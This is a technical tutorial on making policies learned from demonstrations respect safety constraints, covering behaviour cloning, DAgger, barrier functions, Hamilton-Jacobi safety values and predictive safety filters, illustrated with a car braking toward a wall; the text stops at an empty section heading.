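# Enforcing safety constraints in imitation-learned policies over multi-step horizons

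## Policies learned from demonstrations and the constraints placed on them

In imitation learning, engineers record an expert doing a task, such as driving a car or controlling a robot arm, and train a neural network to produce the same actions in the same circumstances, instead of writing rules for the machine. The expert is usually a person but can also be another program. Sometimes very little data is enough. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, trained a pair of inexpensive robot arms on tasks such as slotting a battery and opening a condiment cup, and reached success rates of 80 to 90 per cent with ten minutes of demonstrations.

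Recordings of this kind pair sensor readings, such as camera images, with the actions the expert took. The log of a careful driver contains thousands of images and steering angles, but no rule that the car must stay off the pavement. A safety constraint is such a rule, written as a condition on the machine's state and actions. Researchers in robotics, driving and control theory have found many ways to impose one on a learned policy, and the guarantees these methods provide differ considerably.

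### States, actions and cloning

Control theory describes a machine by its state $x_k$ at time step $k$. For a car that means position, heading and speed, together with the same quantities for the traffic around it. The machine takes an action $u_k$ (control engineers say "input"), and the dynamics $f$ determine the next state:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$$

Here $w_k$ stands for disturbances, such as wind or unexpected friction. The notation follows *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the overlap between machine learning and control. A policy $\pi$ maps the machine's observation $o_k$ to an action. Repeatedly applying the policy and then the dynamics produces a rollout. The observation often contains less information than the state. For example, a camera image shows a person's hand but does not give its distance in centimetres, which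 is what a constraint would limit.

Behaviour cloning is the plainest form of imitation learning. Given $N$ recorded pairs of observation and expert action, it adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make the average squared difference as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \pi_\theta(o_i) - u_i \rVert^2$$

This is ordinary regression. A common non-human expert is model predictive control (MPC), which optimises over a finite number of future steps, applies the first action of the solution, and then solves again. Schoellig and colleagues explain that cloning an MPC is attractive because the network's running time is constant and often much shorter than the optimiser's.

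### Equal error, unequal danger

The cloning loss penalises a policy for deviating from the expert, whether or not the deviation causes a collision. Suppose a robot drives along a corridor and each action sets how far it moves sideways. It has plenty of room in 999 of 1,000 recorded states, but in the remaining one it is 5 cm from the wall, and the expert drives straight on. Two cloned policies match the expert perfectly in the 999 easy states and miss by 10 cm in the tight one. Policy A moves away from the wall and ends up 15 cm clear, while policy B moves towards it and crashes, yet both have a mean squared error of 0.1 square centimetres. A third policy that alternates between 1 cm errors to the left and right has a mean squared error ten times as large but never hits the wall.

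Squaring the error removes its sign, which *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (Cao, Joa and Borrelli, 2025) calls a "lack of direction-specific penalties". Averaging over 1,000 states then dilutes the error at the one state that matters.

Both problems have appeared in driving research. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) compares two networks whose steering predictions look about equally good on recorded data. In simulation, one completes most of its trials, while the other crashes in every trial, typically because it mistimes a turn or takes it in the wrong direction. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 models in the CARLA driving simulator to see how well error on recorded data predicts a driving score, which combines the share of the route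 completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions. Two error measures favoured in earlier work correlated with the score at only 0.22 and 0.56. Giving more weight to moments when the network was uncertain raised the correlation to 0.69, compared with about 0.61 for the best older measure. All 82 models are variants of one design, so the exact figures may not carry over to others. But Aich and colleagues offer a general explanation: real driving logs are almost entirely uneventful, and a merge to the left can have the same squared error as a merge to the right even when only one of the lanes is empty.

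### Distribution shift and DAgger

The corridor example measured error at recorded states. Once a policy acts for itself, its actions also affect which states come next. After a 10 cm mistake, the robot is somewhere the expert never was, and the training data contain no examples of what to do there. This difference between the states in the data and those the policy encounters is called distribution shift. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain that a policy's earlier outputs affect its later inputs, which violates supervised learning's assumption that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. One mistake therefore makes the next more likely, and in the worst case the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length.

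Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), is a loop:

1. Collect trajectories from the expert and train a first policy on them.
2. Let that policy act, optionally handing control back to the expert for some fraction of the steps, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain on the whole set, and return to step 2.

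After several rounds, the loop returns the policy that does best on validation. Ross and colleagues tested the loop on a 3D racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a near-optimal planner as the expert.

With DAgger, however, the learner must reach the bad states before anyone can label them. This is harmless in a video game, but on a physical machine it means letting a half-trained policy drive. Cao and colleagues list the expense of collecting such data among DAgger's drawbacks, and Zhao and colleagues add that people find it slow and unnatural to supply corrections through a remote-control rig. DAgger also leaves the loss unchanged. It gives the policy relevant examples near the wall, but the loss still penalizes an error towards the wall exactly as much as an error away from it.

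### Action chunks and diffusion policies

Many recent robot policies output a sequence of actions at once, called an action chunk. In the general form given by Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, the policy produces a chunk of $H$ actions from one observation, the robot executes the first $h$ of them, and the policy then produces a new chunk from a fresh observation. Zhao and colleagues introduced chunks in their system to reduce compounding errors. If the robot executes whole chunks, the policy makes only one decision every $H$ steps, so there are fewer chances for one mistake to lead to another. To keep the motion smooth, they also query the policy at every step and take a weighted average of the overlapping predictions for each step.

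A policy that executes longer chunks of actions reacts more slowly. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) varied the number of executed steps and found that eight worked best on most of their tasks. At ten commands a second, the rate in one of their real-robot experiments, eight steps last 0.8 seconds. A hand can enter the robot's path in that time, and the policy will not respond while it is still executing the chunk.

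The policy that Chi and colleagues built addresses a different weakness of cloning. Suppose half the demonstrators steer left around a pillar and half steer right. The action with the lowest squared error is the average of the two, which leads straight into the pillar. A diffusion policy avoids the averaging by generating a chunk out of random noise. During training, the procedure takes a demonstrated chunk $A^0$, adds noise $\varepsilon^j$ of a randomly chosen strength $j$, and trains a network $\varepsilon_\theta$ to predict the noise from the observation and the corrupted chunk. To act, the policy draws pure noise $A^J$ and cleans it up in $J$ steps:

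$$A^{j-1} = \alpha\left(A^{j} - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(o, A^{j}, j) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)\right)$$

Each step subtracts some of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise, with $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ following a fixed schedule. Depending on the starting noise, the result is usually close to "left" or "right", seldom in between. According to *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget* (2026), the computation grows with the number of cleaning steps, while Zhao and colleagues' policy needs a single pass through the network. Chi and colleagues used only ten steps, with a delay of 0.1 seconds on a desktop graphics card. Because the process is random, the same observation can lead to a different chunk the next time, so checking that one chunk is safe does not establish that another is.

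### What a constraint can promise

"The robot must not hit the wall" can mean at least three different things.

The strictest reading is a hard limit, which must hold at every step without exception:

$$g(x_k, u_k) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } k$$

For the corridor robot, $g$ could be 2 cm minus the distance to the wall. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes limits on the state, such as staying in lane, from limits on the input, such as a motor's maximum force. Input limits are easy to keep because the controller sets the input and can cap it. State limits are harder because the next state also depends on the dynamics and on disturbances.

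A probability limit allows some failures. In the form that Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adopt, the whole episode must stay inside an allowed set $\mathcal{C}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$P\left(x_k \in \mathcal{C} \text{ for all } k = 0,\dots,T\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

A safety constraint over a whole horizon must bound the probability that every time step is safe. Brunke and colleagues bound the probability for each time step separately, which is a much weaker guarantee. If a robot is safe at each step with probability 0.999, independently of the other steps, it stays safe for 1,000 steps only 37 per cent of the time.

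Finally, a limit on expected accumulated cost assigns a cost $c$ to undesirable states and actions and caps the average total per episode:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{T} c(x_k, u_k)\right] \le d$$

This form is among the most popular in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute its popularity to the cost having the same mathematical structure as the reward, which lets the same algorithms handle both. They also show that the chance of at least one violation is never larger than the expected number of violations. If every forbidden step costs 1 and the budget $d$ equals $\delta$, a policy that stays within the budget therefore also satisfies the probability limit. The reverse does not hold, because a robot that leans against the wall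 for fifty steps counts as one failed episode under the probability limit but as fifty units of cost under the budget.

A policy that collides once in a thousand episodes, with each collision lasting one step and ending the episode, breaks the hard limit however it behaves in the other 999. It meets a probability limit of 1 per cent, since its collision rate is a tenth of that, but would fail a limit of one in ten thousand. Its expected cost is 0.001, well within a budget of 0.01. If each collision lasted fifty steps instead, the expected cost would rise to 0.05, five times the budget, although the probability of a collision would be unchanged. A claim that a policy "satisfies its safety constraint" therefore means little without the type of constraint and its numerical limit. Testing does not quickly settle whether the constraint is met either, because a run of a hundred episodes would show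 no collision about nine times in ten.

Engineers often soften a hard limit by replacing $g \le 0$ with $g \le \epsilon$ and penalising any positive $\epsilon$, so that the optimiser still returns an answer when no action satisfies the original limit. Schoellig and colleagues note that in convex problems, a large enough penalty ensures that the original limit is violated only in those cases.

### Enforcement in training and at run time

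A constraint can apply to the policy during training or to its actions during operation. Enforcement in training changes the loss or the data so that the network's own outputs tend to respect the limit. Cao and colleagues, for example, add a term to the squared error that grows as the probability that the car can recover from the next state falls. The trained network then runs on its own, so it needs no measurement of the state and can work from camera images. However, this training doesn't guarantee that the network will respect the limit, and how well it does so in unfamiliar states has to be tested.

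Run-time enforcement leaves the network unchanged and puts a safety filter between it and the motors. The filter checks each proposed action and replaces any unsafe one with a safe one, usually the closest available. This can enforce a hard limit if the filter's state estimate and its model of the dynamics, including the size of the disturbances, are accurate. Most filters assume that the full state is available, but a camera-driven robot does not have it.

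*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends combining soft shaping in training with a hard filter in operation. That seems sensible, but the advice comes from reinforcement learning, where the policy can train with the filter on. In a small demonstration by Schoellig and colleagues, a learner that balanced a pole on a cart learned faster that way. A cloned policy usually first runs with a filter in deployment. Römer and colleagues point out that existing demonstrations come from robots without such a mechanism, so a correction that steers around an obstacle can itself cause distribution shift by leaving the robot in a state no demonstration covers.

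Both approaches have to deal with violations that become unavoidable several steps before they happen. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, 40 metres from a wall, will not hit the wall in the next tenth of a second, so a check on its current or next position passes. But if its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 56 metres to stop and is already too close. Control theorists address this with safe sets, which contain only states from which some permitted action keeps the system in the set, and with barrier functions, which limit how fast the machine may approach the edge of such a set. Another method is to predict many steps ahead and constrain the whole sequence. The first of two recurring questions in this field is how to make a condition on one step cover many, and what happens to that condition when the prediction is wrong.

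Demonstrations of recovery from danger are the most useful for safety and the hardest to get, because someone has to put the machine in danger first. An optimiser can compute such recoveries in simulation, and a learned world model or the policy itself can generate thousands of trajectories. It is unclear when these can replace an expert's demonstrations.

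## Constraints on the next state

A constraint on the next state can require either that the state be allowed or that the machine still be able to avoid every forbidden state from then on. The difference matters for a car that is driving straight at a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at no more than 5 m/s². From speed $v$ it needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop, which is 40 m at 20 m/s. Its controller chooses a new acceleration every 0.1 s, and a state is allowed if the distance $d$ to the wall is not negative.

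When this car is 30 m from the wall, a crash is already unavoidable, and full braking only reduces the impact speed to 10 m/s. But if the policy keeps driving at 20 m/s, the car will be 28 m away one step later, which is allowed. A check that the next state is allowed therefore passes fifteen times in a row, and it first rejects an action when the bumper is already touching the wall.

In *The region of inevitable collision*, LaValle (2020) gives that name to the set of states from which a machine will hit an obstacle whatever actions it takes. The region grows with the machine's momentum. At 10 m/s the car cannot avoid the wall once it is within 10 m, at 20 m/s within 40 m, and at 40 m/s within 160 m. A machine without momentum has no such region. The robot in the corridor example had no momentum, because each action set how far it moved and it could always choose zero, so checking its next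 position would have been enough. In more complicated surroundings, the region can extend a long way from any obstacle. In LaValle's example, a small aeroplane flies into a cave of winding corridors and may be unable to avoid a crash from the moment it enters. *Inevitable collision states* extends the idea to moving obstacles, whose dynamics matter as much as the machine's own.

### Safe sets, reachable tubes and safety values

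A safe set must exclude all these doomed states. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) defines the maximal control invariant set $\mathcal{K}$ as the largest set of allowed states in which every state $x$ has a permitted action $u$ with $f(x,u) \in \mathcal{K}$. The definition is deliberately circular, so the next state also has such an action, as does every state after that. For the car, $\mathcal{K}$ consists of the states with $d \ge v^2/10$. At 40 m and 20 m/s, the car is exactly on the boundary of $\mathcal{K}$. One step of full braking takes it to 38.025 m and 19.5 m/s, which is also on the boundary because $19.5^2/10 = 38.025$.

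Some smaller sets are also control invariant. The stationary states form one, since a parked car can stay parked. Another contains the states from which the car can stop by braking at a gentle 2 m/s², which at 20 m/s means keeping at least 100 m away. A constraint based on a smaller set is just as safe but rules out a lot of harmless driving.

*Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines the backward reachable tube as the set of states from which the system enters a failure set within a time $T$, regardless of the control. If $T is too short, the tube omits some states from which a crash is unavoidable. In one second of full braking, the car at 30 m covers 17.5 m, so it lies outside the one-second tube, although it will crash after two seconds. Stopping from 20 m/s takes four seconds, so the four-second tube contains all such states at speeds up to 20 m/s. Once the tube stops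 growing as $T$ increases, the allowed states outside it make up the maximal safe set.

The Hamilton-Jacobi safety value replaces this yes-or-no answer with a number. It starts from a function $\ell(x)$ that is positive for allowed states and negative for failures. For the car, $\ell$ can simply be the distance $d$. Hirsch, Fernández Fisac and Herbert (2025), in *Viscosity CBFs*, define the value over a horizon $T$ as the smallest $\ell$ along the trajectory, under the best possible control:

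$$V(x,T) = \sup_{u(\cdot)}\ \min_{0 \le t \le T} \ell(x(t))$$

In discrete time a recursion produces the value one step at a time. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, use a version with a worst-case disturbance $w$. With $j$ as the number of steps still to go, it reads

$$V_0(x) = \ell(x), \qquad V_{j+1}(x) = \min\left\{\ell(x),\ \max_{u}\min_{w} V_j(f(x,u,w))\right\}$$

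For the car at 30 m, without disturbances, the value starts at 30 m. It falls to 12.5 m with ten steps to go, to zero with twenty, and to −10 m with forty. Adding more steps doesn't change it, because the car has stopped by then. The calculation lets the car pass through the wall, so −10 m means that even the best braking would leave the car 10 m past it. The final value is $d - v^2/10$ in general, which gives +5 m for the car at 45 m.

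A positive final value therefore means the state is inside the safe set and outside the tube. When there are disturbances, the value is calculated for the worst case. If the brakes might deliver only 4 m/s² on a wet road, the value becomes $d - v^2/8$, and for the car at 45 m it drops from +5 m to about −5 m. With or without disturbances, the current state's value summarises forty steps of lookahead, and a one-step check can use it.

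### The barrier condition

Requiring the next state to have a non-negative value would keep the car safe. But the policy could then drive on at full speed until just short of the last possible moment, and brake as hard as it can from there. Barrier functions prevent this by also limiting how fast the margin may shrink. In the discrete-time form that *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives, the safe set contains the states with $h(x) \ge 0$, and each of them must have a permitted action that satisfies

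$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the condition only requires the next state to be in the safe set. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the car may use up at most a fifth of its remaining margin in each step.

Take $h = d - v^2/10$, $\gamma = 0.2$ and the car at 45 m. Its margin is $45 - 40 = 5$ m, so the margin after the next step must be at least 4 m. If the car brakes at $a$ m/s² for 0.1 s, then

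$$d' = 45 - 2 + 0.005a, \qquad v' = 20 - 0.1a$$

$$h' = d' - \frac{v'^2}{10} = 3 + 0.405a - 0.001a^2$$

Setting $h' \ge 4$ gives $a \ge 2.48$, so the car must brake at at least about 2.5 m/s², half its maximum. Coasting would leave a margin of 3 m, which is safe but reduces the margin faster than the condition allows. If the car always brakes as little as the condition permits, it needs about 3.0 m/s² on the next step and 3.3 m/s² on the one after, and the required braking rises towards 5 m/s² as the margin shrinks.

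$\gamma$ determines where the car starts to brake. Coasting at 20 m/s reduces the margin $h$ by 2 m per step, and the condition permits a loss of at most $\gamma h$, so the car must brake once $h$ falls below $2/\gamma$. That happens 42 m from the wall for $\gamma = 1$, 50 m for $\gamma = 0.2$ and 80 m for $\gamma = 0.05$. Because $\gamma$ limits the loss per step, the same value is far more permissive in a controller that runs ten times as fast.

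Hirsch and colleagues see this limit on the speed of approach as the real advantage of barrier functions, since older theorems can already certify that a set is invariant. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes the corresponding weakness of Hamilton-Jacobi control, which can be overly conservative or switch rapidly between extreme actions. The paper combines the two methods by computing a value function with a barrier-style limit built in.

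The combination is natural in one respect, because the safety value is already a barrier function. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, note that the safety value's safe set is the maximal control invariant set. *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* (2019) proves that, in discrete time, the existence of a barrier function is necessary and sufficient for invariance, so the difficulty is finding one. Hirsch and colleagues point out that a system can have many barrier functions and no standard method produces a suitable one, whereas choosing $\ell$ fixes the safety value uniquely.

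The distance to the wall, $h = d$, is an obvious candidate, but with $\gamma = 0.2$ it is not a barrier function for this car, even though it fits the same inequality. A car coasting towards the wall from 45 m meets the condition at every step down to 11 m, because it covers 2 m per step, which is less than a fifth of the distance. At 9 m the condition permits a loss of 1.8 m, but the car covers 1.975 m even under full braking, so no action meets it. *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (Freire and Nicotra, 2025) reports that practitioners often use unproven candidates like this, which can perform well after tuning but lack the guarantee.

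### The nearest safe action

Suppose a cloned policy proposes to coast at 45 m. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the car may brake at anything from about 2.5 to 5 m/s², and a safety filter that changes the proposal as little as possible brakes at 2.5. Cao and Borrelli write this operation as a projection:

$$\Pi_{\mathcal{C}(x)}(u) = \arg\min_{u' \in \mathcal{C}(x)} \lVert u' - u \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{C}(x)$ is a set of actions that lead from $x$ back into the safe set. If the policy proposes braking at 4 m/s², that action is already in $\mathcal{C}(x)$ and stays unchanged. If it proposes accelerating, that action is replaced by braking at 2.5 m/s².

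For the car, $\mathcal{C}(x)$ is an interval and the projection is trivial. More generally, Schoellig and colleagues explain that the filter's optimisation problem is convex, and so easy to solve reliably, if the next value of $h$ is a concave function of the action. Linear dynamics with a concave barrier function meet this condition. A pillar in the middle of the road violates it because the safe steering angles then form two separate intervals, and a tiny change in the policy's proposal can switch the nearest safe action from left to right. If the action combines steering with braking, "nearest" also depends on the units, so someone has to decide how much extra braking counts the same as one degree of extra steering.

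The projection accounts for only the current action and uses no information about the task. Cao and Borrelli warn that an unsafe policy can trigger frequent or large corrections, after which the trajectory drifts far from the intended behaviour. A robot whose actions are filtered this way can therefore satisfy every constraint but fail to complete its task.

### Why one step can be enough

A one-step check keeps a machine safe for all time if four premises hold:

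1. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains only allowed states, and from each of them some permitted action leads back into $\mathcal{S}$.
2. The machine starts in $\mathcal{S}$.
3. The model predicts the next state correctly.
4. At every state the machine visits, it takes an action that the model predicts will lead back into $\mathcal{S}$.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the machine is in $\mathcal{S}$ at step $k$. Because $\mathcal{S}$ is invariant, some action leads back into it. The machine takes such an action and the prediction is correct, so the machine is in $\mathcal{S}$ at step $k+1$. Since it started in $\mathcal{S}$, it never leaves. Cao and Borrelli attach nearly the same conditions to their definition of safe actions.

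*Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023) shows that applying the barrier condition $k$ times yields $h(x_k) \ge (1-\gamma)^k h(x_0)$. With $\gamma = 0.2$, a car that starts with a margin of 5 m still has at least 4 m after one step and 0.54 m after ten, and the margin never becomes negative. The argument requires predicting only one step ahead, because the long-term reasoning was already done in establishing that the set is invariant.

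Any of the premises can fail in practice. The set of all allowed states is usually not invariant, which is why the car could pass fifteen checks and then hit the wall.

A machine can also end up outside the safe set without any error by its policy, for instance when a lorry suddenly blocks the road 30 m ahead. *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* proves that a machine outside the set converges to it if every action satisfies the barrier condition. That proof does not help here because, with $h = -10$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, the condition requires a margin of at least −8 m after one step, while full braking only holds it at −10 m.

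An error in the model is harder to notice. If the filter assumes the car can brake at 5 m/s² but the wet road allows only 4, a car travelling at 20 m/s with 45 m to stop has a calculated margin of 5 m, yet crashes at about 6 m/s even under full braking. Planning for the wet road removes this danger, but the car must then keep 50 m away at that speed instead of 40, even when the road is dry. He et al. point out that the barrier condition needs a model at run time because it depends on the next state. They replace it with a function of the current state and action, trained on recorded transitions. This removes the need for a run-time model, but errors in the trained function can break the guarantee. When they learn the function with the help of an expert controller, they can restore the guarantee by adding margins, provided the error has a known bound.

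The hardest part of the condition for imitation learning is that it must hold at every state the machine visits. A policy that satisfies it at all recorded states may violate it at the first state outside the data. Action chunks cause a related problem if the filter checks only the first action in each chunk. With $\gamma = 1$, coasting passes the check 45 m from the wall. If the car then coasts for a whole chunk of eight actions, it is 29 m from the wall at the next check, too close to stop. Checking every action still covers only the sampled instants. At 20 m/s the car moves 2 m per step, so it could hit a thin pole between two allowed states.

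### The cost of the safe set

The car's safe set has a short formula because the car's state has only two numbers and the best emergency manoeuvre is obvious. Most machines have no such formula, and the classical method stores the safety value at every point of a grid. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson et al., 2026) used 81 grid points per dimension, about 530,000 in total, to obtain a reference solution for a three-dimensional problem in which two aircraft avoid each other. At the same resolution, six dimensions need about 280 billion points, or over a terabyte of memory at four bytes each. A quadrotor with a 13-dimensional state needs more than $10^{24}$ points.

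The overview *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) concludes that this exponential growth makes direct application intractable in most cases. Chen and Tomlin's *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (2015) puts the limit at roughly five dimensions, and *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) still describes grid methods as typically accurate below six. Faster computers have hardly raised the limit in a decade because each extra dimension multiplies the work by 81. Chen and Tomlin's method avoids this growth without losing accuracy when a system splits into independent parts, but many machines do not split that way.

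Researchers can replace the grid with a neural network trained to satisfy the recursion, or its continuous-time equation, at sampled states. Feng and colleagues did this in up to 80 dimensions with a false-positive rate of about 2 per cent, where a false positive is a bad state classed as good. Their 80-dimensional problem is an artificial network with one uncontrolled component and 79 controlled ones, chosen because its exact solution is known. Lee and colleagues compared four methods by the share of supposedly safe states from which the resulting controller failed. With each method at its best learning rate, the share ranged from 0.14 to 3.7 per cent on a 13-dimensional quadrotor and from 0.25 to 6.6 per cent on a 40-dimensional artificial system.

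As in the corridor example, these averages can hide the errors that matter most, which for a safety filter are those at the boundary. On the 40-dimensional system, Lee and colleagues also examined 100 two-dimensional slices of the learned safe set. The method with the lowest failure share, 0.25 per cent, drew the wrong number of boundary curves in 72 slices and no boundary at all in nine. Their own method had a failure share of 3 per cent but drew the wrong number of curves in only 27 slices. If the learned set contains any unsafe state, it is not invariant, so the induction no longer applies.

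Givens and colleagues try to make errors cautious by training toward a value slightly below the true one, so that the learned unsafe set contains the true unsafe set. On four simulated systems with up to 13 dimensions, their method classed the fewest unsafe states as safe and had the lowest collision rates of the methods they tested, with only slightly more interventions. They prove that the exact solution of their modified equation never classes an unsafe state as safe. The corresponding guarantee for a trained network needs a bound on the network's error at every state, which a finite number of samples can support only with some probability.

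Imperfect values can still be useful. Feng and colleagues added a one-step barrier filter to a badly tuned controller for a simulated racing car, using a value network whose inputs included an overhead image of the track. Without the filter, the car collided in 56 per cent of trials on familiar tracks and 48 per cent on new ones. With it, the car had no collisions in 50 trials of 40 seconds, at average speeds above 9 m/s. However, 50 trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 6 per cent.

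Another option is to simulate a known emergency manoeuvre from the current state and record the smallest margin along the way. For the car, simulating full braking gives exactly $d - v^2/10$. Freire and Nicotra construct barrier functions from a family of such backup manoeuvres. Since the simulation can't run forever, they stop it after a finite time and require the simulated machine to have reached a set already known to be invariant.

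When the full safe set is unknown or would take too much computation to find, the machine must predict further ahead while it runs. Schoellig and colleagues describe multi-step filters as shifting computation from finding a set in advance to solving an optimisation problem at every step. These filters need only a small invariant set, such as the car's stationary states. At 20 m/s, the prediction must then cover at least four seconds, or forty steps, for the car to come to rest. If it covers only ten steps and does not have to end in such a set, the car at 30 m passes the check again, because after one second of full braking it is still 12.5 m from the wall, travelling at 15 m/s.

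## Extending the constraint to predicted rollouts

At every step, a predictive safety filter searches for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the policy's proposal and ends in a state known to be safe. If it finds one, the machine takes the first action and keeps the rest as a backup plan.

### The optimisation problem

In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) proposed the filter for policies trained by reinforcement learning. It works the same way however the proposed action is generated, and they suggest it could also overrule a student driver.

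Let $\hat u_k$ be the action the policy proposes at step $k$. The symbols $x_{i|k}$ and $u_{i|k}$ stand for the state and action that the filter, at step $k$, predicts for $i$ steps later. The filter solves

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_{0|k},\dots,u_{N-1|k}}\ \ & \lVert \hat u_k - u_{0|k} \rVert \\
\text{subject to}\ \ & x_{0|k} = x_k && \text{(measured state)} \\
& x_{i+1|k} = f(x_{i|k}, u_{i|k}) && \text{(dynamics)} \\
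& u_{i|k} \in \mathcal{U}, \quad x_{i|k} \in \mathcal{X} && \text{(permitted actions, allowed states)} \\
& (x_{i|k}, u_{i|k}) \in \mathcal{Z} && \text{(accurate model)} \\
& x_{N|k} \in \mathcal{S}_f && \text{(terminal condition)}
\end{aligned}
$$

where the three lines containing $i$ must hold for $i = 0, \dots, N-1$.

The top line penalises changes to the first action only. Changes to the other $N-1$ actions are not penalised, because those actions serve only to prove that the machine can stay safe after the first. The machine usually doesn't carry them out, since the filter replans at the next step.

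The prediction starts from the measured state, and the dynamics $f$ give each later state from the one before. This basic version assumes a perfect model, so it omits the disturbance $w$. At every step of the plan, the state must lie in the allowed set $\mathcal{X}$ and the action in the permitted set $\mathcal{U}$. Each state and action together must also lie in $\mathcal{Z}$, the set of combinations for which the model is accurate, so that the predictions are reliable.

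The last line is the terminal condition. The terminal set $\mathcal{S}_f$ contains only allowed states from which a known controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. For the braking car, this set could be the stationary states, with a controller that keeps the brakes on.

Cao and colleagues write the same problem for a cloned policy and then set $N = 1$. The sequence shrinks to a single action, the only predicted state is the next one, and the constraints reduce to a permitted action with

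$$f(x_k, u_{0|k}) \in \mathcal{S}_f.$$

This is the next-state constraint, and minimising the distance to $\hat u_k$ is the projection onto the safe actions.

If $\mathcal{S}_f$ is already the maximal safe set, a longer horizon $N$ does not change which actions the filter accepts, because any state from which the machine can reach $\mathcal{S}_f$ without a violation is in $\mathcal{S}_f$ by definition. Prediction is useful when the computed $\mathcal{S}_f$ covers only part of the maximal safe set, because the filter can then accept actions that lead to some of the safe states outside $\mathcal{S}_f$.

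A pendulum experiment in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), an earlier version of the same paper, shows how much planning several steps ahead can make up for a small terminal set. A learner had to swing a simulated pendulum up to 180 degrees without passing 185. Every plan had to end within 20 steps in the terminal set, which covered only slow movement within 30 degrees of hanging straight down, where the motor can be switched off. The learner still got the pendulum upright after eight attempts, or 30 seconds of experience. It never broke the limit with the filter, but did without it.

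### Why the last state needs a condition

Suppose an engineer leaves out the terminal condition and requires only that the car stay clear of the wall for ten steps, or one second. The car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 18 m from the wall. Even under full braking it needs 40 m to stop, so a crash is certain. But it travels only 17.5 m in the first second, so it passes the check despite being 50 cm from the wall and still moving at 15 m/s.

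If the policy proposes coasting, the filter accepts the proposal unchanged, because coasting for one step and then braking fully for nine covers 17.975 m, which also passes. A tenth of a second later, the car is 16 m from the wall and no sequence passes, so the filter has no solution and the car will hit the wall at more than 15 m/s.

A long enough horizon would prevent this. For speeds up to 20 m/s, 41 steps are enough, one for the proposed action and 40 for braking to a standstill. With only 40 steps, a car that coasts at 20 m/s for the first step would still be moving at 0.5 m/s when the prediction ended. A car at 40 m/s needs 81 steps. These numbers are easy to find for a car and a wall, but Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues (2023) point out in *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* that the required horizon is generally unknown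 and may be too long to compute with in time.

A terminal condition makes short horizons safe, but it also restricts the car by an amount that depends on the terminal set. The table shows the minimum distance from the wall at which the filter can find a plan for a car moving at 20 m/s. The "gentle" set contains the states from which the car can stop by braking at only 2 m/s².

| Steps in the horizon | No terminal condition | Must end in the gentle set | Must end at a standstill |
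|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 m | 97.0 m | no plan |
| 10 | 17.5 m | 73.8 m | no plan |
| 20 | 30.0 m | 55.0 m | no plan |
| 30 | 37.5 m | 43.8 m | no plan |
| 40 | 40.0 m | 40.0 m | 40.0 m |

The true requirement is 40 m. Without a terminal condition, every shorter horizon lets the car come too close. The gentle set keeps the car farther away than necessary, but each additional step reduces the excess distance. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the general effect, in which longer horizons increasingly enlarge a small, conservative invariant set.

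Requiring each plan to end at a standstill is the simplest fix and the most restrictive. The car can shed only 5 m/s in ten steps, so above that speed the filter can't find a valid plan, even on an empty road a kilometre long. Lunardi and colleagues warn that ending at rest avoids the difficult task of computing a safe set but can drastically reduce the set of states from which the controller works. With the full safe set as the terminal set, ten steps would be enough to recover the exact stopping distance of 40 m. If the car started 18 m from the wall, it would end the plan 0.5 m away at 15 m/s, still needing 22.5 m to stop, so the filter would reject the plan.

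### The shifted backup plan

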